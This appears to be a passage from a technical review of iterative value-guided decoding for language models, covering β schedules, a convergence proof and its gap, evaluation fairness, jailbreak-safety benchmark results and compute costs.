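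At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight value function takes 14 GB of memory, so three take 42 GB. That is more than twice the 16 GB of the 8-billion-weight base model that Zhang and colleagues guide with them, but less than a third of the 140 GB of their 70-billion-weight base model. The memory needed grows with the number of objectives. With their 7-billion-weight base model, Carleton and colleagues ran nine rounds in total for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so the accumulating rule would have needed nine value networks rather than the three they needed.

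A developer could shrink the collection by training one network to imitate the others. Carleton and colleagues did this for their three objectives, using a single network with three outputs, and accepted some loss of accuracy. One network could also learn the sum of value functions in an accumulating policy, because the sum is a single number per prefix, but this would require another training stage and add more approximation error.

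### Choosing β for each round

With β₁ fixed, β₂ sets how much the second value function counts relative to the first in the beam search. When β₂ is very large, the round-one ranking stays in place. When β₂ is near zero, the search ranks chunks by the second value function alone, as the replacing rule would.

Zhang and colleagues kept β₁ at 1 and varied β₂ on both of their tasks. For Reddit summaries they tried values from 1 to 2. A value of 1 gave the highest win rate with both sizes of base model, and they used it in all three rounds. Since 1 was the smallest value they tried, the best setting may be lower. For instruction following they tried values from 0.6 to 2.5, and the best results came between 1.5 and 2. They chose 1, 2 and 2.5 for the three rounds.

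Zhang and colleagues say they use the rising schedule to keep later rounds stable and close to the previous policy. This also makes sense for the beam search, because a low weight on the newest value function keeps the new ranking similar to the old one. In the instruction-following test, giving the newer value function more weight than the older one did worse, which suggests that the older one is still useful there. But this test used only 200 instructions from the benchmark that supplies the final results. If they chose the schedule from this test, the results for later rounds may be slightly too favourable.

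The two tasks don't support a general rule that β should rise. A developer with a new reward model would have to test β₂ again, preferably on prompts not used in the final evaluation.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the accumulating rule approaches the highest average reward any policy can achieve. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy and π\* the policy with the highest J. Answers have at most H tokens, rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and there are T rounds with m answers in each. In round t, β equals √t/ω, where ω is a constant that depends on T and on the assumptions below. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from these rounds satisfies

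J(π\*) − J(π_best) ≤ 2 H r_max √( ln T · ln C / T ) + 2 H r_max √( C · ln( T|F|/δ ) / m ).

The first term is the error left because the policy has had only T updates. It falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, apart from the slowly growing ln T. The second term comes from learning values from a finite sample, and more rounds don't reduce it. The version in the appendix has an extra factor of about 16 in this term.

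The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The value network can represent the exact values of every policy in the sequence. F is the set of functions it can represent, and the bound treats this set as finite.
- The base model sometimes does everything π\* does. C is the largest ratio between how often π\* reaches a prefix and chooses a token there and how often the base model does.

The second assumption is very demanding for text. A prefix contains everything written so far, so by the last token C is a ratio of the probabilities of whole answers. In the tree, π\* always writes A and then d, which the base model writes 5% of the time, so C is 20. Suppose instead that π\* always writes one particular 53-token summary, and the base model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. C is then 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. The first term contains only ln C, which is 37, but the term still exceeds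 r_max, the largest possible gap, until T passes six million. The second term is small only if m is far greater than C. Best-of-N would probably find the summary with about C samples and no value function.

The theorem shows that the procedure moves in the right direction, but it can't explain why two or three rounds help. The experiments also don't follow the theorem's schedule, which would make β grow in the proportions 1, 1.41 and 1.73. The theorem doesn't show that a rising β is better than a constant one, either. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier result for constant β has a faster rate, one over the number of rounds, and they defend the rising schedule on practical grounds.

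### How the proof works

The proof uses the identity behind TRPO to split the gap between π\* and the current policy into one difference for each prefix that π\* visits. Each difference is the average value of the tokens π\* chooses minus that of the tokens the current policy chooses, where the values are those of the current policy. The proof then replaces these values with the learned ones and deals with the errors separately.

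For the learned values V̂, the reweighting formula gives an inequality at every prefix:

average of V̂ under π\* − average of V̂ under πₜ ≤ r_max²/(2β) + β · [ KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) − KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ].

If π\* chooses much better tokens than the current policy, reweighting must bring the policy noticeably closer to π\*. The policy can only come closer until it reaches π\*, so π\* can't keep choosing much better tokens than the policy in every round.

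When the inequality is divided by β and summed over the rounds, every KL term except the first and last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last term has a minus sign, so dropping it leaves a valid bound. The first measures the distance from π\* to the base model, and the proof bounds its total over all steps by H ln C. The remaining term is the sum of r_max²/(2β²), which grows only as fast as ln T when β grows as √t.

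The left side is now a sum of gaps in which each round has weight 1/β, and the weights add up to at least ω√T. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a weighted average of the gaps, and choosing ω to balance the two terms that depend on it gives the first term of the theorem. The best round is at least as good as this average, but the last round can be worse, so the guarantee covers only the best one. A late round can lower the reward because the values are learned. If they were exact, the last round would be the best by the policy improvement theorem.

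### A gap in the proof

At least in the June 2025 preprint, one step in the proof's treatment of value errors does not follow. In each round, the developer fits the value function to answers from the guided policy, so the regression lemma bounds the error on prefixes that the guided policy visits. Zhang and colleagues instead state the bound for prefixes that the base model visits, and then use C to extend it to the prefixes that π\* visits. The lemma justifies this only in round one, when the guided policy and the base model are the same.

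In later rounds, the guided policy may cover the best answers better or worse than the base model. In the tree, round one with β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 0.05 to 0.30, so the second value function trains on more of the relevant text. With β = 0.1, the same round lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.0025. The second batch then contains the best answer about once in 400 samples, compared with once in 20 for the base model. The constant C is 20 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

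The theorem would need the stronger assumption that the guided policy in every round also covers what π\* does. The largest ratio over all rounds would then replace C in the second term. This ratio is finite if C is, because reweighting never reduces a probability to zero, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The first term doesn't depend on this step.

Liu and colleagues make an informal argument with a similar weakness, since a higher reward does not guarantee better coverage. They reason that the guided policy favours high-reward text and so must visit prefixes closer to those of the optimal policy. But in the tree with β = 0.1, guidance raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.01 while making the branch with the best answer far rarer.

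One remedy is to let the base model write the opening of some training answers and have the guided policy finish them. The labels still reflect how the guided policy performs, but the prefixes now include branches it rarely takes. Zhou and colleagues do the reverse. Using a larger β in the first round also helps, because it keeps more of the base model's alternatives in the second batch.

### When to stop

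Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds in both of their main experiments. Liu and colleagues settled on two after a third gave only a slight gain in dialogue, although their algorithm, as written, continues until convergence. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so a small gain may not justify another round.

Carleton and colleagues instead added rounds until the guided model earned a higher average reward than the baselines at a similar or lower KL divergence. The number of rounds varied with the objective and the base model. With the 7-billion-weight model, they used two rounds for summary quality and two for faithfulness to the source. With the 13-billion-weight model, summary quality needed only one round, while humour needed three instead of two.

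This rule makes the comparison with the baselines less informative, because Carleton and colleagues checked it on the test prompts. If a method gets another round whenever it is behind, its final lead is partly a result of the stopping rule. The figures also differ between versions of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, four rounds on helpfulness give a reward of 2.31 at a divergence of 18.6 nats, compared with 2.10 at 17.8 nats for PPO. The earlier figures for the guided model were 2.11 at 33.2 nats, so the revision removes most of the excess divergence.

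It is safer to set aside some prompts for deciding when to stop and use others for the final test. After each round, the developer measures reward and divergence on the first set and keeps the best policy within the chosen KL limit, even if it isn't the newest. Under the accumulating rule, the developer can go back a round by removing the last value function. Under the replacing rule, training overwrites the old value function, so the developer has to save a copy before each round.

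## Measuring what each round adds

A second round can raise a guided model's score for reasons other than policy iteration. Each round supplies more training data, and under the accumulating rule it also adds another value network. A later round may also just strengthen the guidance, which a smaller β can do in a single round. An experiment has to rule out these causes before the gain can be attributed to better values.

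### What a fair test needs

The answers need a judge other than the reward model that guided their generation. Guidance favours answers that this model scores highly, including those it scores too highly, so its scores measure how well a method optimises the reward but may not reflect a loss of quality. A second reward model is a better judge, particularly if it was trained on different preference data. Many experiments instead use a large language model to compare pairs of answers. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and the order of the two answers can affect the result. Careful experiments therefore correct for length and present each pair in both orders.

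The methods should also generate the same number of tokens. A search that generates 16 candidates and keeps the best will usually beat a single answer from the same model, so it should be compared with best-of-16 using the same reward model. If a method draws one answer from a reweighted policy, the comparison should be at equal KL divergence from the base model, because moving further from the base model can raise the reward.

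The last requirement is a one-round control, a version of the method trained only on answers from the base model. Ideally, it gets as many training answers as all the rounds of the full method combined. Under the accumulating rule, it should also have as many value networks as the full method, because three networks trained separately on base-model answers would partly cancel one another's errors. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report one-round results, but they trained their one-round value functions on less data than the full method used.

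The main experiments meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Experiment | Judge | Equal number of tokens | KL divergence reported | One-round control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | A larger reward model, GPT-4o-mini | Against best-of-16, not DPO | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, instructions | GPT-4 | Against best-of-16 | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, average rewards | Apparently the guiding reward model | Between value functions | For sampling only | For beam search only |
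| Liu and colleagues, dialogue win rates | GPT-4 | Unclear | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, instructions | GPT-4 | Between value functions | No | Yes |
| Carleton and colleagues, average rewards | The guiding reward models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carleton and colleagues, win rates | Qwen 2.5 72B | Yes | Against one rival only | No |

Small test sets also make win rates imprecise. If a method wins a share p of n independent comparisons, its win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near a 50% win rate, this is 2.9 percentage points for 300 prompts and 1.8 points for 805.

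Two methods often answer the same prompts and face the same opponent, so the gap between their win rates can be estimated more precisely. If the judge's verdict differs between them on a share d of the prompts, a small gap has a standard error of about √(d/n), where n is the number of prompts. The papers do not report d. If d were 20%, the standard error would be 2.6 points for 300 prompts and 1.6 for 805. A gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

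### Three rounds on Reddit summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested their Reddit summariser and a smaller version of it on 300 posts. In the smaller version, the base model has 1 billion weights, the same as the value functions. GPT-4o-mini compared each summary with one written by a person, and a 6.9-billion-weight reward model scored it.

The baselines for the guided models were best-of-16, ARGS, CARDS and direct preference optimisation (DPO). CARDS also guides generation with a reward model, while DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The guided models' win rates and rewards rose with each round. After three rounds, the smaller model's win rate was 14 points above DPO's. The larger model overtook DPO in the third round, by 2 points.

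The 14-point lead is too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 4 points even if we treat the two win rates as separate samples. The 2-point lead is smaller than one standard error under any plausible assumption, so the two methods perform about equally well on the larger model. The comparison also favours the guided models, which search through 16 candidates while DPO generates only one summary. DPO with best-of-16 would have been a fairer baseline.

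Zhang and colleagues print the scores for two posts, one about overeating and one about dating:

| Post and base model | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeating, 1B | −4.91 | −0.36 | −3.28 | −1.10 | 1.64 |
| Dating, 1B | −5.53 | −3.56 | −3.65 | 0.98 | 2.83 |
| Overeating, 6.9B | −4.88 | 2.30 | 2.83 | 3.20 | 4.44 |
| Dating, 6.9B | −3.52 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

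The examples in the table were chosen to illustrate steady improvement, so they are not evidence of how often it happens. In one of them, the smaller model's round-one summary of the overeating post ends by starting over. Its round-three summary is a single connected account with a request for advice.

One score also shows why a reward model is an imperfect judge. The larger model's round-two summary of the same post ends in a long row of full stops, yet it scores 3.20, while the summary a person wrote scores 3.08. The 6.9-billion-weight judge was trained on the same collection of summary preferences as the 1-billion-weight reward model that guided the search, so the two may share mistakes.

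### Instruction following, round by round

The larger experiment used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. Value functions with 7 billion weights guided Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. GPT-4 judged the answers against its own and against those from best-of-16. The table gives length-controlled win rates. Weak-to-strong search, one of the competing methods, also searches over chunks, but scores each chunk by how much more probable it is under a small fine-tuned model than under the untuned version of that model.

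| Method | 8B against GPT-4 | 8B against best-of-16 | 70B against GPT-4 | 70B against best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.71% | 38.77% | 43.11% | 42.39% |
| ARGS | 30.62% | 36.51% | 43.02% | 42.01% |
| Weak-to-strong search | 36.20% | 44.13% | 45.37% | 50.00% |
| Best-of-16 | 39.61% | 50.00% | 47.45% | 50.00% |
| One round | 41.06% | 55.42% | 49.00% | 53.39% |
| Two rounds | 42.20% | 55.75% | 49.75% | 55.69% |
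| Three rounds | 43.11% | 57.00% | 49.77% | 55.62% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 30.71% to 43.80% for the 8-billion-weight model, but its detailed results give a final figure of 43.11%. The abstract of the earlier workshop paper by Zhang and colleagues also gave 43.80%, so the higher figure may be left over from that version. For the 70-billion-weight model, the abstract and the detailed results agree on a rise from 43.11% to 49.77%. In the detailed results, the smaller model with three value functions therefore did as well against GPT-4 as the larger model without guidance.

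Most of the improvement over the base model came in round one, which accounted for 83% of the gain for the 8-billion-weight model and 88% for the 70-billion-weight model. The three rounds added 10.35, 1.14 and 0.91 points for the smaller model, and 5.89, 0.75 and 0.02 points for the larger one.

These shares overstate the first value function's contribution, because the guided search also uses the reward model to choose among its finished answers. Best-of-16 makes the same kind of choice without a value function, and it raised the smaller model's win rate by 8.90 points. In the more informative direct comparison with best-of-16, the smaller model scored 5.42 points above even after one round, and two more rounds added 1.58 points. For the larger model, the figures were 3.39 and 2.23.

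After three rounds, the lead over best-of-16 is convincing, at about four standard errors for the smaller model and three for the larger one. The evidence that later rounds help is much weaker. Rounds two and three together added 2.05 points to the smaller model's win rate against GPT-4, which is 1.3 standard errors if d is 20%. With the same d, a one-point gain would equal two standard errors in an experiment with about 8,000 instructions.

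The smaller model improved in every round against both opponents, with or without the length correction. These four measures are not independent tests, because GPT-4 judged the same answers for all of them. For the larger model, the third round lowered two of the measures slightly and raised the other two.

The advantage of a single round over best-of-16 also depends partly on the length correction. Without the correction, the smaller model won 37.32% of comparisons with GPT-4 after one round and 40.00% after two, compared with 38.14% for best-of-16. The difference between one round and best-of-16 is within the noise.

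More data in round one might have worked as well as more rounds. In the earlier 200-instruction test with 16-token chunks, doubling the training set to 8,192 examples raised round one's win rate against best-of-16 by 3.4 points, more than the 1.58 points that rounds two and three added in the main experiment. The smaller test was too noisy to prove that data matters more, but its result is a reason to give the one-round control as much data as the full method.

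### Later rounds and wider searches

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of candidates in the search, giving best-of-N the same number of tokens each time. Both methods improved with more candidates, but best-of-N levelled off earlier. The first-round value function fell behind in the wider searches, while guidance from later rounds continued to improve.

They suggest that the first value function had too little training data. Its errors do more harm in a wider search, because with more candidates the search is more likely to find one that the value function overrates. Later value functions learn from answers that this search selected, so they may correct such errors. Averaging several networks would also help, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. If the pattern holds elsewhere, tests with 16 candidates understate the benefit of later rounds for larger searches.

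### Iterative Value Refinement with a one-round control

Liu and colleagues isolate the second round more directly by comparing their full two-round method with the same method stopped after the first round. With beam search, the second round raised the average reward for summaries only from 4.25 to 4.3. The base model scored 3.2, so the second round contributed less than 5% of the total gain.

The second round helped more in dialogue than in summarisation. It raised the average dialogue reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third round brought it to about 3.15. The two tasks have different reward models, so their points are not directly comparable, but each gain can be compared with the gap between the best and worst trained value functions after one round for the same task. The second round's gain was about three times that gap in dialogue and a quarter of it in summarisation.

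These averages come from 300 prompts per task. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from the choice of prompts. They describe only one reward model for each task, so the scores apparently come from the same model that supplied the training labels. The results show that a second round raises that reward in dialogue, but measuring quality would require a separate judge.

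Liu and colleagues also plot reward against KL divergence for token-by-token sampling. For summaries, their method reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while the other methods stayed below 3.2. In dialogue, it reached 1.75 at a divergence of 0.3, while DPO levelled off at 1.65. The plots omit the one-round control with four answers per prompt, so the advantage could come from the extra answers instead of the second round. The divergence is measured at the token level, and if it is an average per token, 0.8 corresponds to 40 nats over a 50-token summary.

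GPT-4 provides the independent check for dialogue. It compared each method's answers with the base model's:

| Method | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Iterative Value Refinement | 77.52% |
| DPO | 72.45% |
| Value augmented sampling | 68.49% |
| IPO, a variant of DPO with more regularisation | 66.55% |
| FUDGE | 64.85% |

With 300 prompts, the first figure has a standard error of 2.4 points. The improvement over the base model is clear, but the 5-point lead over DPO is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two rates as separate samples. The table again has no one-round control. The paper doesn't describe a correction for length or answer order, and it is unclear about whether the guided answers came from sampling or beam search.

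One printed dialogue shows that a guided answer can sound helpful and still be wrong. A user suggests that sharks don't have many bones. The guided model replies that they have a few key bones, and that their lack of bones makes it hard for them to go extinct. Sharks have no bones, and the claim about extinction makes no sense.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, two rounds gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% against GPT-4, higher than the rates for the base model, the one-round control and both rival value functions. Liu and colleagues infer from the lead over the rival value functions that iteration is particularly useful for complex tasks. But that lead also includes the effect of sampling four answers per prompt, so only the smaller lead over the one-round control is evidence about iteration.

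### Using one value function with several models

As noted earlier, the value function that Liu and colleagues trained on the 3-billion-weight model's answers also helped a smaller and a larger model. With beam search, the scores were:

| Base model | Score unguided | Score guided |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −7.71 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.56 | 13.34 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7.67 | 20.42 |

Each guided model scored higher than the next larger model without guidance. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the scores are probably from the guiding reward model, so people may not prefer the smaller guided model's answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a value function trained on the 8-billion-weight model's own answers would have guided it better.

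If this result holds more generally, a developer could, in later rounds, collect guided answers from a small, fast model and use the resulting value function with a larger one. The policy improvement theorem would not cover this, because the values would describe a different policy from the larger model's.

### Safety under jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 such prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and used 4,800 for training and 200 for testing. They used two models: Llama 3 Instruct, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and a public "uncensored" variant. They trained a separate value function on each model's answers, then tried both value functions with each model. They used LlamaGuard-2, a safety classifier, to evaluate the responses.

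| Base model | Safe responses, unguided | With values from Instruct | With values from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 92.87% | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Uncensored Llama 3, 8B | 65.27% | 81.04% | 86.17% |

Guidance clearly helped the uncensored model, with gains of 16 and 21 points, both more than three standard errors. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 200, or out of 1,000 across five seeds, so it is unclear exactly how they were calculated.

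The uncensored model's value function did better with both base models. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it learned from more varied answers. A simpler version is that the Instruct model gave unsafe answers only about 7% of the time, so its value function had few failures to learn from. But the 5-point difference between the two value functions on the uncensored model is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

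The training and test prompts came from the same set of attacks, so the results don't show how well the method resists new ones. A model could also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, and the experiment didn't measure how often the guided models refused harmless requests. The paper doesn't name the reward that trained these value functions, so it's unclear whether LlamaGuard-2 is an independent judge. It also doesn't report a one-round control, so it's unknown how much the second round contributed to safety.

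### MAVIS against fine-tuned models

Carleton and colleagues compared their guided models with models fine-tuned by PPO. They used 100 held-out prompts per dataset and sampled three answers to each. The base models were Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and each value function started from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The February 2026 revision gives these results:

| Objective and base model | Rounds | Guided reward | PPO reward | Guided KL (nats) | PPO KL (nats) |
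|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 7B | 4 | 2.31 | 2.10 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Harmlessness, 7B | 3 | 2.66 | 2.46 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Humour, 7B | 2 | 2.38 | 2.36 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness, 13B | 4 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| Harmlessness, 13B | 3 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Humour, 13B | 3 | 2.47 | 2.48 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Summary quality, 7B | 2 | 1.75 | 1.59 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| Faithfulness, 7B | 2 | −0.35 | −0.54 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
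| Summary quality, 13B | 1 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Faithfulness, 13B | 2 | −0.30 | −0.27 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The guided model earned more reward than PPO in eight of the ten comparisons. Carleton and colleagues mention only faithfulness with the larger model as an exception, but PPO was also slightly ahead on humour. The guided model also had a lower divergence in four of those eight comparisons. Its divergence was higher in the other four, so the table can't show which method makes the better trade-off in them.

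The scores came from the reward models used for guidance. PPO optimised the same rewards, so comparing the scores is a reasonable test of optimisation, though not of quality. The stopping rule described earlier also favours the guided models.

These results give only indirect evidence about later rounds. Under the stopping rule, running a fourth round for helpfulness implies that three were not enough. Han and colleagues report that their one-round method also outperformed PPO and DPO, with results comparable to best-of-128, so beating PPO is not itself evidence that iteration helps.

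For an independent judgement, Carleton and colleagues gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight and asked Qwen 2.5 72B to compare answers. It judged each pair in both orders. The rivals combined the two objectives in different ways:

- MOD combines the next-token probabilities of models fine-tuned for each objective. The guided models won 56.5% of comparisons with 7 billion weights and 59.5% with 13 billion.
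- Rewarded Soups averages the weights of those fine-tuned models. The guided models won 67.5% and 62%.
- MOODPO fine-tunes one model to follow objective weights stated in the prompt. The guided model lost with 7 billion weights, winning 35.5%, but won 62% with 13 billion.
- PARM guides a frozen model with one value network that takes the objective weights as input. With the Alpaca 7B base model, the guided model won 52%.

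Each rate is based on 200 judgements of only 100 pairs, so its standard error is between about 3.5 and 5 points. The wins over Rewarded Soups and the loss to MOODPO are fairly clear, but the result against PARM can't be distinguished from a tie.

The judge compared only answers generated with equal weights, so that tie doesn't conflict with the reward scores measured with all the weight on one objective. There, the guided model's reward was 36% higher than PARM's for helpfulness and 22% higher for harmlessness. These percentages exaggerate how precisely we can compare the methods, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score would change both percentages without changing any answer.

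### Which models and tasks the tests cover

All these results come from the groups that developed the methods. They tested base models from the Pythia and Llama families, including Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama. The newest, Llama 3.2, came out in September 2024, so the three papers provide no evidence about models released in 2025 or 2026. Guidance may improve stronger base models less, as the smaller gains for Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval suggest.

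None of the three papers includes tests on mathematics, programming or other reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks would remove the problem of an unreliable judge. The closest evidence is a gain of about one percentage point from a second round in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests. Because their training target never changes, that gain doesn't show the benefit of measuring the values of an improved policy.

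## Comparing the cost with best-of-N and fine-tuning

Guided search generates as many tokens as best-of-16, but it also runs value functions on the candidates. Best-of-16, a simpler search with the same frozen model, may therefore need less compute. Fine-tuning may also need less, because after a one-off change to its weights, the model can answer with a single sample and no extra networks.

### Counting the work for one answer

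The Reddit summariser uses three value functions, 16 candidates and 16-token chunks. For summaries of 53 tokens, the base model generates 16 × 53 = 848 tokens, the same number as in best-of-16. Each value function scores the 16 candidates after 16, 32 and 48 tokens, which makes 3 × 16 × 3 = 144 calls. The reward model then scores the 16 finished summaries, as in best-of-16. Also running the value functions on the finished summaries would bring the total to 192 value calls, but the last 48 would not affect the result, because the reward model's scores determine the final choice. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 159 value calls because it counts 53 tokens as 3.3 chunks.

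Counting arithmetic operations is more informative than counting calls, because a network with 70 billion weights does far more computation per token than one with 1 billion. A network needs roughly two operations per weight to read or generate a token. The next table applies this rule to the four pairings that Zhang and colleagues tested, with three value functions in each. The figures assume that every network reads each token only once, and they exclude the prompt.

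| Base model | Each value function and the reward model | Work relative to best-of-16 | Work relative to one unguided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1B | 2.4 times | 75 times |
| 6.9B | 1B | 1.3 times | 25 times |
| 8B | 7B | 2.4 times | 72 times |
| 70B | 7B | 1.3 times | 22 times |

A comparison at equal numbers of tokens therefore favours guided search. Guided search with 16 candidates takes about as much computation as best-of-38 would with the 8-billion-weight model, or best-of-20 with the 70-billion-weight model.

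### Latency, caching and batching

These estimates depend on caching. A language model can store its intermediate results for text it has already read, so each new token takes little extra computation. A value function can do the same and read only the 16 new tokens at each stop. Without a cache, it has to reread the post from the beginning. If the post has 400 tokens, 144 uncached calls read 57,600 tokens of post, whereas three value functions with caches read 1,200. However, each network needs memory for its own cache, and the program has to copy the cached results whenever it extends one beam in several ways.

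Batching reduces the waiting time because a processor can score 16 candidates in one pass. The 144 calls become nine passes, which take as long as three if the value functions run in parallel on separate processors. Generation pauses during each pass. Best-of-16 has no such pauses, but neither search can show the user any text until the reward model has chosen an answer. Token-by-token guidance can display text as it is generated, but it pauses at every token, or 53 times for a full-length summary.

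Liu and colleagues' timings for summaries show how much those stops slow generation. Guiding every second token took 1.5 times as long, and guiding every token 2.7 times as long, as guiding every fourth. These ratios roughly fit a simple model in which guiding a token takes five times as long as generating it. Guiding every token would then take about six times as long as no guidance, even though the value function has only a third as many weights as the base model. The dialogue timings don't fit this model. Guiding every fourth token instead of every token can make generation at most four times as fast, but the measured ratio was 4.4, so something else, such as the length of the answers, must also have differed.

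Rashid and colleagues timed several methods against fine-tuned models. They used a base model with 1 billion weights and guiding networks of the same size, and generated 100 summaries with each method:

| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Guiding-network calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
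| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |
| Fine-tuned with PPO | – | – | 2 | 2.05 |

Controlled decoding made ten value calls per token, took more than 14 times as long as the fine-tuned models, and got a much lower reward. This comparison used a single round of guidance. Later rounds could raise the reward, but under the accumulating rule they would also increase the time.

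Rashid and colleagues' own method, FaRMA, trains a network to score every possible next token in one call. Its reward matched that of the fine-tuned models within the standard errors of about 0.15. On dialogue, a guiding network half the size of the base model cut the time for 50 answers from 5 minutes to 3, but the reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41. The unguided model took 2 minutes. Scoring all tokens in one call could speed up policy iteration, although Zhou and colleagues found that networks that do this are slightly less accurate than those that score one candidate at a time.

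### The claim of exponential savings

Zhang and colleagues state that, under ideal conditions, guided search matches best-of-N with exponentially fewer tokens. Their proof compares each method's chance of finding the single best answer. The vocabulary has A tokens, the answer has H tokens, each chunk has L tokens, and the search generates U candidates at a time.

1. If the base model draws every token uniformly from the vocabulary, it writes the best answer with probability 1/Aᴴ. Best-of-N finds it with probability of about N/Aᴴ, as long as this is small.
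2. The next chunk of the best answer has probability 1/Aᴸ, so it is among the U candidates with probability of about U/Aᴸ.
3. If the values are perfect, the search keeps that chunk whenever it appears.
4. The search has to succeed for all H/L chunks, which happens with probability (U/Aᴸ)^(H/L), or U^(H/L)/Aᴴ.

The two methods are therefore equally likely to succeed when N = U^(H/L). Best-of-N generates NH tokens and guided search generates UH, so best-of-N generates U^(H/L − 1) times as many. For the summariser, N is 16^3.31, or about 9,700 samples, and best-of-N generates about 609 times as many tokens as guided search. It also makes 61 times as many scoring calls, using the formula that gives 159 value calls for guided search.

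Guided search saves compute by keeping partial successes. It can select a good first chunk, discard the other candidates and continue from there, while best-of-N has to get every chunk right in the same sample. This advantage is real, but the number 609 depends on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

The first is the uniform draw. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-4's, the calculation gives both methods a success probability of about 10⁻²⁶¹, so neither would ever find the answer. A real language model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. The algebra still works if good chunks are merely rare, but it breaks down when they are common, because more attempts add little to a search that almost always finds one.

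The proof also describes a different search from the one in the experiments. The proof's search keeps a single beam, the best partial answer, and samples 16 continuations of it at every step. The experiments keep four beams and sample four continuations of each. When good chunks are very rare, the equivalent number of samples is therefore at most 16 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, even if the last five tokens count as a full chunk. That many samples would use 64 times as many tokens as the guided search.

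To see what happens with more plausible probabilities, suppose that the base model writes each of the four chunks of the best answer with probability q once the earlier ones are in place. With perfect values and the best partial answer in one beam, the comparison becomes:

| q | Chance that guided search finds the best answer | Samples best-of-N needs for the same chance | Ratio of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
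| 0.01 | 0.0009% | 909 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 337 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 27 | 1.7 |

Most users need a good answer rather than the best one, and good answers are more common, so the last row may be closer to ordinary use. Errors in the value function reduce the advantage further. If it keeps the right beam only half the time at each of its three choices, the figure of 337 samples falls to about 42. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few rounds may not make the values accurate enough for the guarantee to apply.

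### What happens at equal budgets

The wider searches described earlier, in which best-of-N had the same number of tokens, give a better idea of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested up to about 36 candidates. According to the proposition, the number of samples best-of-N needs should have risen from about 100 with four candidates to 143,000 with 36.

With perfect values, extra candidates would never hurt, so the first-round value function's poor results at large budgets show that it was far from perfect. Guidance from later rounds kept outperforming best-of-N, which levelled off, so well-trained guidance gets better results from the same number of tokens.

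These results do not show an exponential saving, because Zhang and colleagues did not increase N until best-of-N caught up. It might never have caught up, since a reward model with errors can select worse answers from a larger set. The early levelling-off of best-of-N suggests that adding enough candidates to equalize the work would not have closed the gap.

Han and colleagues compared their one-round method, which scored 20 candidates for each token, with best-of-128. GPT-4 preferred their method's summaries in 49.1% of comparisons, close to a tie. They put the saving in computation at a factor of at least six, and a simple count gives a similar figure. If the value function is as large as the base model, each guided token takes as much computation as 21 ordinary tokens. Best-of-128 generates 128 tokens for each one it keeps, so it takes 6.1 times as much computation, not counting the reward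 model.

### What training costs

Liu and colleagues also claim that Iterative Value Refinement takes less computation to train than DPO and IPO. For their dialogue experiment, they estimate 2.0 × 10¹⁵ operations per training batch for Iterative Value Refinement, 4.0 × 10¹⁵ for DPO and IPO, and 0.25 × 10¹⁵ for the one-round methods FUDGE and value augmented sampling.

These estimates are in the ratio 8 : 16 : 1, which matches network size multiplied by answers per prompt and by rounds. Iterative Value Refinement trains a 1-billion-weight network on four answers in each of two rounds, which gives 8. DPO and IPO train an 8-billion-weight model on two answers, which gives 16. The one-round methods train the same network as Iterative Value Refinement on one answer, which gives 1. If Liu and colleagues calculated the estimates this way, the figures cover only the training passes and leave out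 the work of producing the data.

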